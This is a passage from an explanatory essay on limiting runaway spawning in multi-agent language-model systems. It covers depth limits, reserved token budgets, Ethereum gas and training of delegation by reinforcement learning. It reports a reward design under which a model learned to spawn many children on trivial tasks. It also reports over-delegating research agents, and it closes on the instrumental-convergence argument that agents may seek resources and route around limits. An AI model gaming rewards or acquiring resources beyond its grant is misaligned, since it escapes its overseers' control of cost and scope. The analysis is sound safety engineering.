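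Chains are a worse case. If each agent passes its whole task and remaining tokens to a single child, the chain reaches 100 agents and uses all 2,000,000 tokens on start-up, without doing any of the task. A depth limit of 3 would have stopped it after 80,000 tokens. A budget caps the loss from runaway spawning, but it limits useful work and waste equally, which is a good reason to keep a depth limit as well.

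### Reserving tokens before each call

The harness can't know exactly what a model call will cost until the call ends, because the length of the answer is unknown. Ye and Tan (2026), who propose formal budgets for agents in *Agent Contracts*, call this a critical limitation. A harness that checks the budget only between calls can block the next call but can't stop the current one from going over budget.

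The problem grows when agents run in parallel. Suppose a tree of agents shares a budget of 2,000,000 tokens, tracked by one counter. The harness adds the tokens each call used when the call finishes, and allows a new call if the counter is below the limit. The counter stands at 1,990,000 when 20 agents each request a call at the same time. The harness allows all 20, because 10,000 tokens remain. If each call uses 50,000 tokens, the final total is 2,990,000, which is 990,000 over the limit.

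Reserving the tokens first prevents this overshoot. The harness follows these steps:

1. Before a call, it works out the most the call could cost, from the length of the input and a maximum length for the output.
2. If the agent has at least that much left, the harness subtracts it at once and sends the call. Otherwise it refuses the call.
3. When the call finishes, the harness compares the actual cost with the reservation and refunds the difference.
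4. When an agent starts a child, the harness subtracts the child's grant from the parent's budget. When the child and its descendants have finished, it returns what they didn't use.
5. An agent that can't afford another call stops.

In the example, all 20 agents ask for 50,000 tokens while only 10,000 remain, so the harness refuses every call. If 120,000 tokens had remained, two calls would have gone ahead. The check and the subtraction must happen as one indivisible step, or two agents could both pass the check before either reservation takes effect. Refunds don't weaken the proof, because they only replace a grant with the smaller amount the child's branch used.

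In Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026), parallel agents that shared an unprotected counter exceeded the budget limit in all 30 runs. Three more careful versions, including an ordinary Python counter with a lock, never exceeded it in 30 runs each. One of the three used Rust, a programming language whose compiler can treat a budget as an object with a single owner, so code that gives the budget to a child and then spends it again doesn't compile. The Rust version's limit is no tighter than the locked counter's, but a programmer can't forget to apply it.

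Reservation depends on knowing the true maximum. Khan warns that some models produce hidden reasoning tokens that providers bill for but the maximum output length doesn't cover. For those models a reservation may be too small, so the harness also needs the provider's controls on reasoning.

A cautious estimate has the opposite problem of reserving too many tokens. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times what calls used, and other agents can't use the excess until the harness returns it. If each call uses 10,000 tokens but reserves 50,000, a budget of 2,000,000 supports 40 calls at once instead of 200. Near the end of a run, the harness would refuse an agent's 10,000-token call even if the agent had 40,000 tokens left. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought reservations close to actual use, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

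### A worked example with a child that runs out

Suppose a user gives an agent 1,000,000 tokens to audit a program with four modules. The agent uses 60,000 tokens to read the layout and plan the work. It grants 200,000 to each of four children and keeps 140,000. The harness sets aside 15,000 of each child's grant for a final report.

Child A finishes easily. Child B starts two children of its own with 50,000 tokens each, and its whole branch uses 155,000. Child C also finishes, but child D has the hardest module. After it has used 180,000 tokens and checked 11 of 18 files, its next call could use 25,000. It has only 5,000 left outside the reserve for its report, so the harness refuses the call and allows one last call for the report. Child D uses 10,000 tokens to list the faults it found and the seven files it didn't reach.

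| Branch | Granted | Used | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| B and its two children | 200,000 | 155,000 | 45,000 |
| C | 200,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| D | 200,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |

The four branches return 245,000 tokens, which brings the first agent's balance to 385,000. The agent grants 150,000 to a fifth child to check the seven remaining files. That child uses 125,000, and the first agent uses 40,000 to write the final report. The run uses 780,000 tokens across eight agents.

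Without refunds, the recovery would have been impossible, because the first agent would have had 140,000 tokens and the fifth child and the final report together needed 165,000. The reserve for child D's report also mattered, because without it the harness could have let D spend its whole budget checking files and then stopped it before it reported. D's findings would then have existed only in its own context, and the first agent might have spent tokens on all 18 files again.

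### Telescript permits and Ethereum gas

Engineers designed budgets for self-copying agents in the 1990s. General Magic built Telescript, a language for programs that could travel between computers to run errands for their owners. These agents contained no language model, but they could create other agents and run up charges on other people's machines. An early online summary, *Info on Telescript*, called secure permits crucial to stopping agents from creating a "crash-limited number of clones".

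A permit, attached to each agent, recorded what the agent could do and how much it could use. According to *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996), a permit could grant the right to create other agents and set a maximum lifetime, a maximum size and an allowance of computation. *More crypto in real life…* (1994), a mailing-list post, gives the unit of the allowance as the teleclick. An agent could give its children only capabilities it had itself, and it had to share its allowance with them, so creating more agents didn't increase the total computation available.

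Telescript destroyed any agent that tried to exceed its allowance, and White's sample program shows how to avoid losing the agent's work. In the program, a shopping agent goes to a warehouse to wait for a price to fall. Before leaving, it places itself under a temporary permit for 90 percent of its time and computation. If it exceeds that permit, the system notifies it instead of destroying it, and it uses the remaining 10 percent to return home and report. The reserve for child D's report serves the same purpose.

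Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people run small programs called contracts, has used a conserved budget on a much larger scale. Every instruction uses a set amount of gas. Whoever starts a contract pays for a quantity of gas in advance, and the contract fails if the gas runs out. A contract can call another contract, which can make further calls, and all of them use gas from the same purchase.

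Ethereum originally relied on a depth limit too, of 1,024 nested calls, and attackers found a way to exploit it. *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs* explains that a malicious contract could call itself 1,023 times and then call its victim, which would behave unexpectedly because it could not make any calls of its own.

Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, replaced the depth limit in practice with a rule about gas. A contract can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas and must keep the rest. A program that starts with $G$ units can therefore give a call at depth $d$ at most

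$$G \times \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^d.$$

After 100 levels, about 21 percent of the gas is left. Since each call also uses gas, Buterin estimated that nesting would stop at a depth of about 340. The old limit of 1,024 stayed in the code, but programs could no longer reach it.

A harness could apply the same rule to agents but give the parent a larger share. Suppose each agent uses 20,000 tokens to start and can pass on at most half of what remains. From a budget of 2,000,000, an agent at depth 5 could receive about 43,000 tokens, but one at depth 6 would get less than 12,000 and couldn't start. Every parent would also keep enough to deal with a child that fails.

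The disadvantage is that deep work then needs a much larger budget at the top. IOV Labs' *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2020) makes this objection to Buterin's rule. A program with 44 nested calls needs about twice as much gas up front as it would without the rule, although its owner gets the unused part back. If agents keep half, the top agent needs 1,740,000 tokens to support a task at depth 3 that needs 200,000.

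Ethereum shows that a conserved budget can govern programs written by strangers, some of them hostile. But a gas limit is easier to enforce than a token budget, because the gas an instruction will use is known before it runs, whereas the number of tokens a model call uses depends on the length of its answer. Within a transaction, a contract also waits for each call to finish before it continues, so parallel calls never draw on the same gas.

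### Formal proposals for language-model agents

Ye and Tan attach a contract to each agent that specifies its inputs, outputs, skills, resources, time, success criteria and reasons to stop. The resources can include tokens, calls, web searches and dollars, and exhausting any one ends the contract. A parent can divide its budget equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each subtask, or by considering the children's requests. The parent keeps a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, and unused budget returns to a shared pool. With 1,000,000 tokens, a 10 percent reserve and four children, an equal split gives each child 225,000 tokens.

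One test of divided budgets covered 50 research topics, with a researcher, an analyst and a reporter working in sequence. The grants never added up to more than the total budget. In one run, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor acted only between steps. The test used three fixed agents, so it provides little evidence about trees in which agents spawn more agents.

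In a second experiment by Ye and Tan, agents with contracts used an average of 3,461 tokens per run on 70 programming problems, against 34,606 for agents without them. The token limit can't explain much of this saving, because the contract allowed 50,000 tokens and the average run used only 7 percent of that. The agents with contracts also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and their prompts told them how much budget remained. Those differences probably account for most of the saving. The success rate was lower with contracts, at 52.9 percent against 60.0 percent. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a sample of 70 problems is too small to rule out a real decline.

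*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of budget conservation for a system of coding agents. Each agent's budget has six parts: rounds, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. The proof applies the same bottom-up argument as above to each part separately. The appendix starts with a rule that counts only the children's budgets, but this gives too weak a bound, so the proof also counts the parent's own use. Retries draw on the same budget as first attempts, so they can't increase the total.

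Their harness can check a planned tree in one pass, before it makes any model call, and reject it if the budgets don't fit. In their example, an orchestrator with 30 rounds and 100 tool calls divides all of them among its three children. Under the strict rule, that plan is valid only if the orchestrator takes no rounds and makes no tool calls itself, which would be easy to miss without a mechanical check.

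For this guarantee, Talluri and colleagues assume that each tool call uses a fixed amount of resources, that every search ends within a fixed depth and that an agent has finitely many possible actions at each step. The proof also requires each agent's own use to stay within its budget, which they say their software ensures by checking before each operation. But before calling the model, their published algorithm checks only whether the agent has already reached a limit, so an agent that has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens could still begin a call that uses 10,000. To guarantee the token limit, the software must also reserve tokens for each call or strictly cap how many the call can use.

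When resource use varies, as it does with language models, the guarantee covers only average use. Talluri and colleagues add an upper bound on the chance of a large overrun, but it is weak for small budgets. For an agent with a budget of 10,000 tokens and at most five steps of up to 6,000 tokens each, the upper bound on the chance of using at least twice the budget is 33 percent.

Checking in advance also requires the plan to exist before the agents run. Runaway spawning typically happens when agents add to the tree as they run, so a harness has to check each addition when an agent requests it. This adds almost no delay, since Talluri and colleagues measured the check at 0.65 microseconds and a model call usually takes at least a tenth of a second. They tested on a simplified substitute for a standard coding benchmark and didn't test a runaway tree, so the support for the bound comes from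 the proof. Their other main result, a drop in wrongly chosen agent arrangements from 30.1 to 8.2 percent, is about how the system picks an arrangement, not whether agents stay within their budgets.

### Refunds that come too early

Both proposals rely on the harness having an accurate record of which calls took place. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a budget can fail when the harness has no reliable record. A parent has permission for two payments and gives one each to workers A and B. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its request, but the reply gets lost. After a wait, the harness marks A as failed and returns A's permission to the parent, which passes it to B. Worker B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments with permission for two, although each step in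 the accounts looked correct.

The same can happen with model calls. If a harness stops waiting for a slow call and refunds its 50,000-token reservation, the provider may still finish the call and charge for it. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the harness can't distinguish a lost request from a delayed reply. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the reservation until the provider confirms the charge or proves that there will never be one. If the provider does neither, the tokens stay reserved permanently.

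This makes the limit reliable but leaves some of the budget unusable. That is clearly the better choice for a payment or an irreversible message, but many builders would reasonably accept a small overshoot on a few cents' worth of tokens. Zhu and Wang checked their design by running automated searches of its possible states and deliberately crashing two cooperating programs, but they did not test it with a live model. Their proof also assumes that agents can spend only through the component that enforces the budget.

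### Shared token budgets in coding tools

OpenAI added a token budget for whole delegation trees to Codex in June 2026. Before that, Codex did not add up the token use of agents running in parallel, according to *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026), a guide on an independent website. The contributor rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] track and remind shared rollout budgets* describes how the change lets a parent and its children share one count. Codex tells the agents their budget at the start and reminds them periodically. When the budget runs out, Codex aborts the current turn, according to *Rollout Token Budgets* (2026), a guide on the same website.

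Codex's budget is a common pool, not divided into separate shares for each child. If the harness enforces the total exactly, the limit of $B/c$ agents still holds, because it depends only on the total. Dividing the budget also protects branches from each other. If ten branches share 2,000,000 tokens, one branch that spawns uncontrollably can consume nearly all of them before the others finish. If each branch has its own 200,000 tokens, the runaway branch can waste only its own share.

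A pool that counts tokens after each call, without reserving them first, can also overshoot by the tokens used in calls still in progress when it runs out. With six agents making calls of up to 50,000 tokens, the overshoot is at most 300,000 tokens, but with 200 agents it could reach 10,000,000. A budget enforced this way therefore still needs a cap on how many agents run at once.

A token budget also depends on which tokens it counts. According to rka-oai's description, Codex applies weights to output and uncached input. Another guide on the independent website, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, says that cached input counts too, but OpenAI's own code change is better evidence. In the version of the invented audit where every child copied a long conversation, the tree cost $617, almost all of it for cached input, so a budget that ignored cached tokens would have missed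 most of the bill. A budget in dollars, like the optional one in Claude Code, avoids this problem because it tracks the price.

According to the same guide, when a user forks a Codex session, the fork starts with its own budget. This is reasonable when a person deliberately begins a second line of work, but the first session's budget then no longer covers all the work that came from the original request.

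### Unpredictable costs and uneven subtasks

A user can set an agent's total budget at what the result is worth, without predicting what the task will cost. Similarly, a person who hires a plumber can decide to spend no more than $300 without knowing how long the repair will take. The most common objection to budgets, that nobody can predict the cost of an agent's task, therefore matters less for the total than it may seem.

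Too low a budget can still ruin the work. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, measured how scores changed when models could spend more money on each task.

| Increase in budget | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| $1 to $5 | +30.4 points | +11.2 points |
| $5 to $10 | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| $10 to $50 | +6.7 | +1.3 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the changes above $5 were too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Fable 5 kept improving, but it gained more from the first extra $4 than from the next $45. A moderately generous budget therefore captured most of the benefit on these tasks, while a very tight one reduced quality considerably. The right level differed between the two models, so a team that switches models can't assume its old budget will still suit.

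Forecasting what each child will need is harder to avoid when a parent divides its budget. Suppose a parent splits 900,000 tokens equally among nine children, eight of which need 40,000 each and one of which needs 400,000. The whole job needs only 720,000 tokens, but the ninth child runs out at 100,000 while its siblings have a total of 480,000 left over. Zhu and Wang point out more generally that fixed equal shares are safe but leave idle agents with budget that others can't use. The error can also repeat at every level, since each child may divide its own share just as badly.

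Refunds solve much of this. When the eight easy tasks end, their unused 480,000 tokens return to the parent, which can grant the ninth child the 300,000 it still needs. The harness must be able to pause and resume that child, which may wait a long time if a sibling is slow. A parent can reduce the wait by starting with small grants and adding more when a child reports progress, but this requires extra messages, and the parent has to judge whether the progress is real. A common pool avoids dividing the budget, but it doesn't stop one branch from using tokens that others need.

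Every method of dividing a budget still requires judgement, but a bad division does limited harm because the parent can only misallocate tokens it already has. Without a budget, a parent that misjudges how many children to start can increase total token use indefinitely.

A sudden stop can waste work in ways that a refund doesn't repair. When an Ethereum call runs out of gas, the system undoes the call's changes, so the calling contract continues from a clean state. But an agent stopped partway through a task may have edited half the files in a program or sent three of five emails. The harness can restore the files if it saved copies, but it can't take back the emails.

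Builders can reduce the damage by holding back part of the budget, as White's shopping agent did, and by having agents save their results as they work. Harnesses can also pause a run at the limit and ask a person whether to add more money, which suits interactive work better than an overnight job. A child that stops without leaving any results is especially wasteful, because its parent may start a replacement with the same task and grant. In the 1,000,000-token audit, four such replacements for child D would have needed 800,000 tokens, and each could have stopped at the same eleventh file. Conservation would have kept total use within the original million tokens, but the audit would still not have been finished.

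## The case for teaching agents when to delegate

Suppose a user asks an agent when a company was founded, and the agent starts 50 children to find out. If each child loads 20,000 tokens of start-up context, they use 1,000,000 tokens before they search for anything. A depth limit of 1 and a budget of 2,000,000 tokens both allow this, and a cap of 20 children running at once only slows it down. The run wastes nearly all the money spent on it, even though every limit works as intended.

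Hard limits do nothing until growth reaches them, and then they block useful child agents along with wasteful ones. An agent with better judgement would search once and answer when a task doesn't need help. In the branching model, good judgement means a low $m$ (the average number of children per agent) on such tasks and a higher $m$ on tasks that do need help. Builders try to develop this judgement with written instructions, messages about the remaining budget, or model training.

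### Instructions that match effort to difficulty

The 50 child agents come from early versions of Anthropic's research system. Anthropic found that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task needs, so by June 2025 its prompts included rules for this.

| Type of query | Agents | Tool calls per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 children | 10 to 15 |
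| Complex research | More than 10 children | Not specified |

Anthropic also changed how the lead agent describes tasks, because even a reasonable number of children can waste effort. When the lead agent gave only the instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one child studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give each child an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

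With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the children, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research test. But Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems generally use almost four times as many tokens as single agents. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work well.

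There is less evidence about the rules themselves. Anthropic says they help keep agents from putting too much effort into simple queries, but it doesn't report how many children were spawned before and after the change. It also warns that small changes to the lead agent can change the children's behaviour unpredictably.

The rule for complex research sets no maximum, so an agent that mistakes a simple question for a complex one may start a dozen children. The rule would be riskier if those children could also spawn agents and inherited it, because ten children that each started ten more would bring the tree to 111 agents.

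### Telling agents how much budget remains

A budget message gives the agent current information and lets it adjust, whereas whoever writes an instruction has to anticipate the task. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such messages on single agents that search the web. They gave each agent separate budgets for searches and page visits. After every tool result, the harness showed the agent how much of each budget it had used and how much was left.

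The agents' opening prompt explained how to respond. With at least 70 percent of the allowance left, an agent should explore broadly with three to five searches at a time. Between 10 and 30 percent, it should make one focused search to check a critical fact or settle the answer. Below 10 percent, it should use a tool only if absolutely essential. On BrowseComp, with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were:

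| Allowance per tool | Budget messages | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that agents with the messages matched the accuracy achieved with the larger allowance at 31.3 percent lower cost. At the same allowance of ten, however, the messages raised spending from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. The saving came from the smaller hard limit, and the messages reduced how much that limit hurt accuracy. On 500 programming tasks with a limit of 50 tool calls, agents solved 55.4 percent with the messages and 36.8 percent without them, at almost the same cost.

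Budget messages can also encourage agents to use more of their budget. Without them, agents with an allowance of 100 searches stopped after about 14 on average, often because they thought they had a good enough answer or were stuck. Agents that could see their unused allowance kept searching more when given larger allowances, and their scores kept improving. This is useful on a hard question, but a parent agent that has nearly finished and sees 1,800,000 tokens left might take that as a reason to start more children. The agents in these experiments couldn't start child agents, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

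Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, put the remaining budget into a formula, so the model doesn't have to decide what it implies. Their agent answers a question by exploring several lines of search, which form a tree of branches inside one agent, not a tree of child agents. After each step, the same language model estimates how much progress the step made, and the harness updates that branch's value $V$. The harness then chooses a branch to extend, with a probability proportional to

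$$V^{1/r},$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the budget remaining. The method tracks tool calls and tokens separately and uses whichever fraction is smaller.

Suppose two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, the harness picks the better branch two times in three. With half left, it does so four times in five, and with a tenth left, about 999 times in 1,000. So the agent explores widely at first and then concentrates on the most promising branches. If the tool calls run out or the tokens run low before it has an answer, the harness makes the model answer from the best branch so far.

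With a 20-billion-parameter model and five tool calls, this method gave exactly correct answers 33.8 percent of the time on four sets of questions that require several searches. The comparison method, a majority vote over independent attempts, scored 33.4 percent with 20 calls. Li and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, with a limit of ten calls.

| Method | Exactly correct answers |
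|---|---|
| Independent attempts with a vote | 26.8% |
| Branches chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Branches chosen by estimated value | 30.9% |
| Branches chosen by value and remaining budget | 38.8% |

Indiscriminate branching did worse than no branching because it spread a small budget over too many dead ends. A parent agent that starts children indiscriminately could produce worse results in the same way, although children, unlike search branches, have separate contexts and start-up overhead.

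*Thinking Before Thinking*, a Meta study by Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), gave budget information to agents that delegate. In the study's simpler design, called direct control, one model reads the full history of the run and chooses each action, such as starting workers or submitting an answer. Each worker is either a single model call or a coding agent. Each time the run uses another tenth of its allowed model calls, the harness reports how many calls have been used and how many remain. At nine tenths, the harness sends the agent an instruction to finish on that turn, with a warning that it will otherwise submit the latest worker's output.

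Their main proposal, meta-reasoning, breaks the decision to delegate into four stages. The controlling model assesses the work so far, proposes possible next steps, weighs each one against the resources it would use, and writes the workers' instructions. Only the weighing stage includes the budget. Dahal and colleagues kept it out of the proposal stage so that the model wouldn't discard valuable but resource-intensive ideas before comparing them.

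With the largest call allowances, meta-reasoning scored higher than direct control in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the benchmark. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program by observing how it behaves, it scored 71.5 percent with GPT-5.5, against 63.7 for direct control and 58.0 for Codex. The extra deliberation didn't always help. With Opus 4.8, meta-reasoning scored lower than direct control on an allowance of 400 calls (56.6 percent against 62.7), but about two points higher on 1,200. Each round of deliberation takes at least four calls before any worker starts, so six rounds would leave at most one call for the work itself on an allowance of 25.

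These scores don't show how much the budget messages helped, because Dahal and colleagues told every system its budget. The number of calls each system used is better evidence of restraint. On ProgramBench, direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after about 18 percent of its 1,200 calls, while meta-reasoning used 89 to 101 percent, depending on the model. The prompt for the weighing stage encourages this by including the advice that more refinement is generally safer than stopping early while budget remains. An agent told its budget will tend to use it all under such a prompt, so the hard limit largely determines the cost.

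### How Recursive Agent Optimization trains delegation

Instructions and budget messages don't change the model itself. In 2024, Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch released ReDel, a toolkit for agents that delegate recursively. They reported that some agents tried to do everything themselves, even when the task was too large, while others delegated everything and did no work. *Recursive Agent Optimization* points out that systems of that period gave models a delegation tool they had never learned to use.

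Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon developed Recursive Agent Optimization to provide that training. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. The same model acts as every agent in the delegation tree, so it learns to act as both a parent agent and a child agent.

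The agents work by writing short Python programs, and one of the functions they can call starts a child agent. The model decides whether to call it, how many children to start, what task to give each one and what form the answer should take. It also decides whether the children run one after another or at the same time, and how to combine their results.

Each agent's reward is

$$R = s + \lambda \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,$$

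where $s$ is the agent's success on its own task, from 0 to 1, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the successes of its $n$ immediate children. The second term is a delegation bonus, which is zero if the agent has no children. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent that succeeds and has three successful children out of four receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. If it fails although all four children succeed, it receives 0.4.

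Each agent has its own reward, so a child can earn credit for good work even when the first agent fails. A parent loses part of its bonus if it gives its children tasks they can't do. An agent's grandchildren affect its reward only through the success of its children. Every subtask needed a score, so the trainers used an exact check where one existed and otherwise had another language model judge the work.

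For each task, the training run builds eight separate trees and compares each agent's reward with the average reward of the first agents in the other seven trees. Training makes an agent's choices more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below. For example, if the average is 0.5, a child with a reward of 1 is 0.5 above it, and a child with a reward of 0.4 is 0.1 below.

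Agents deep in the tree could dominate training because they outnumber the others. In a tree with one agent at depth 0, three at depth 1 and nine at depth 2, the agents at depth 2 would account for 9 of the 13 examples. The method gives each depth the same total weight, so the first agent counts nine times as much as each agent at depth 2. After 100 training steps on a set of crafting puzzles, the full method solved 89 percent, compared with 75 percent without the weighting. With neither the weighting nor separate rewards for child agents, it solved 61 percent.

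### What the trained agents learned

The researchers compared these agents with single agents they had also trained by reinforcement learning. The hard crafting puzzles below require long chains of intermediate items. In the document test, agents combine information from very long game transcripts, and in the research test they answer questions that need many web searches. The token figures cover only tasks on which both kinds of agent succeeded or, in the document test, scored above zero.

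| Test | Score, single agent | Score, delegating agents | Tokens, single agent | Tokens, delegating agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting puzzles | 20% | 88% | 8,619,000 | 1,225,000 |
| Long documents | 0.203 | 0.320 | 15,100 | 324,800 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 19,900 | 561,400 |

On the hard puzzles, delegating agents got better results than a single agent and used a seventh of the tokens. A single agent resends its growing history at every step, whereas delegating agents split the work into many short histories. Caching would greatly reduce the price difference. More attempts didn't make up for the lack of delegation. Even with 25 tries at each puzzle, the single agent solved only 48 percent, and it took about twice as many steps as the delegating agents.

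The agents also learned to adjust the shape of the tree. On the puzzles, the depth they used closely followed the depth of the task. On the long documents, nearly all successful runs had one layer of children, which makes sense for dividing a text into pieces. The prompt for the puzzles strongly recommended delegation, so training wasn't the only influence.

The web research agents showed less restraint. On questions that a single agent could also answer, the delegating agents used 28 times as many tokens, and their trees reached an average depth of 2.9. They had learned to delegate more on difficult questions, but they still delegated on questions that didn't need help. Training gave them little reason to work alone, since the reward doesn't penalize tokens or the number of children. An agent that succeeds with 30 children gets the same reward as one that succeeds with three, if the same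 proportion of the children succeed.

### Rewards that produce too much or too little delegation

*Recursive Agent Optimization* describes an experiment in which a small change to the bonus caused runaway spawning during training. The change replaced the children's success rate with the number of successful children. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent could then earn a bonus of 8 from 20 successful children on trivial tasks, but at most 1 for solving its own task. The model learned to start many children on easy, unnecessary work. The number of agents and the time per training step rose uncontrollably, and the success rate on the actual tasks collapsed after step 40. Training stayed stable when the bonus was based on the success rate.

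Even that bonus slightly rewards delegation for its own sake. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent earns 1 for solving a task alone but can earn 1.4 by giving one easy piece to a child. The researchers therefore used the bonus only for the long documents, where the model needed it to start delegating. They set $\lambda$ to zero for the puzzles and web research because the untrained model already delegated enough to learn from.

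Without a bonus for delegating, a model can learn to work alone. Early in training it delegates badly, so it succeeds mostly when it works alone, and training reinforces those attempts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, encountered this problem while training the agent swarm in its model Kimi K2.5. The Decoder reports that Moonshot calls it "serial collapse", in which the lead agent works through a task step by step even though it could run child agents in parallel.

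In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot describes a swarm that splits complex tasks into different kinds of subproblem and works on them in parallel. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such training, a swarm can include up to 100 children and 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot trains only the lead agent. The children run on a fixed, older version of the model and don't start children themselves. Keeping the children fixed makes it easier to trace a better result to the lead agent's decisions, but it also means they don't learn from their work.

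Moonshot's page on Kimi gives the lead agent's reward as

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The lead agent earns $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for starting children, which counters serial collapse. It also earns $r_{\text{finish}}$, which depends on the share of children that finish their subtasks, so unfinished children reduce it. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot encourages parallel work early in training and gradually shifts the emphasis to task success. The model therefore practices delegation enough to learn from it, and later has less incentive to start children just for the bonus.

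A lead agent could still earn both bonuses by handing out easy subtasks. According to the survey, Moonshot also uses a measure called Critical Steps to distinguish real parallel progress from padding and penalize the padding. Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the full training, so outsiders can't easily check how well this works.

A trainer could address resource use directly by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each child. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.05. A child is then worth starting if it raises the chance of success by 0.10, but not if it raises it by 0.03. The penalty is hard to choose because a high one would bring back serial collapse and a low one would leave the waste in place. The right penalty also depends on what the result is worth to the user, which the trainer usually doesn't know.

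### Why these systems keep hard limits

Training and instructions influence an agent's behavior but don't guarantee it. Suppose a trained model delegates sparingly on ordinary tasks, but on one task in 1,000 something unfamiliar raises the average to 1.1 children per agent. Without an outside limit, about 18 percent of those delegation trees would never stop, so 10,000 runs would include about two endless trees. A test of a few hundred runs would probably not include one.

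Unfamiliar tasks are a realistic concern. *Recursive Agent Optimization* trained separate agents for each kind of task and left to future work whether delegation skills carry over from one kind to another.

The people who build these systems add safeguards to the agents' own judgement. Anthropic says it set explicit guardrails to stop its research agents from "spiraling out of control", but doesn't specify them. Liu and colleagues end a run when any tool's budget runs out. Li and colleagues also enforce a fixed budget, and Dahal and colleagues make the system submit an available answer once the budget is used up. Dahal and colleagues' harness checks the budget only between rounds, so workers already running can finish, and some runs therefore used slightly more than 100 percent of their budget.

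*Recursive Agent Optimization* limits both depth and the number of steps each agent may take. On the web research questions that only the delegating agents solved, the delegation trees reached an average depth of 4, the maximum the harness allowed. The depth limit, rather than the agents' judgement, may well have stopped those trees from growing deeper.

People who favour training can accept all this and still argue that training makes hard limits less disruptive. If agents rarely start needless child agents, a builder can set a limit well above normal use, where it will seldom interrupt useful work. The crafting agents trained with a maximum depth of 6 and then worked under a maximum of 12. On the harder puzzles, they delegated up to ten levels deep and still solved 88 percent. A limit of 6 would have cut off the deepest of those trees.

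## The case for treating runaway growth as resource acquisition

People who rely on depth limits, budgets or training usually regard an unneeded child agent as a mistake. Some researchers who study the long-term risks of AI consider the possibility that the parent agent benefits from it. More agents can do more work, which helps with almost any goal. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore keep acquiring agents, computing power or money, and look for another source if a limit stopped it.

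This argument predates language-model agents, and the people who made it had far more capable systems in mind. It is relevant to delegation because a spawning tool gives an agent an easy, authorized way to run more instances of itself.

### From a useful resource to an agent that seeks it

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that exist "unless explicitly counteracted". The main example in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It needs computing power to run its search, and it could use money to buy books and tutors. Breaking into computers and robbing banks would get it these resources, and nothing in its goal counts against either, so it has a reason to do both.

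The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals, including acquiring resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

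For an agent that can start others, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent takes whichever action it expects to serve its goal best.
2. More computing power, money or copies would improve the expected result, at least slightly.
3. By the agent's own measure, getting them costs less than they are worth.
4. Nothing else in the agent's goal counts against getting them.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. An ordinary chess program would win more games on a faster computer, but it does nothing to obtain one because it chooses only among chess moves. The third premise can also fail. Bostrom notes that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to get or use them, or whose rivals already hold them.

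The goal can be modest. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, then check again. Each check adds a little certainty, though less than the one before, so the agent continues unless something else serves its goal better.

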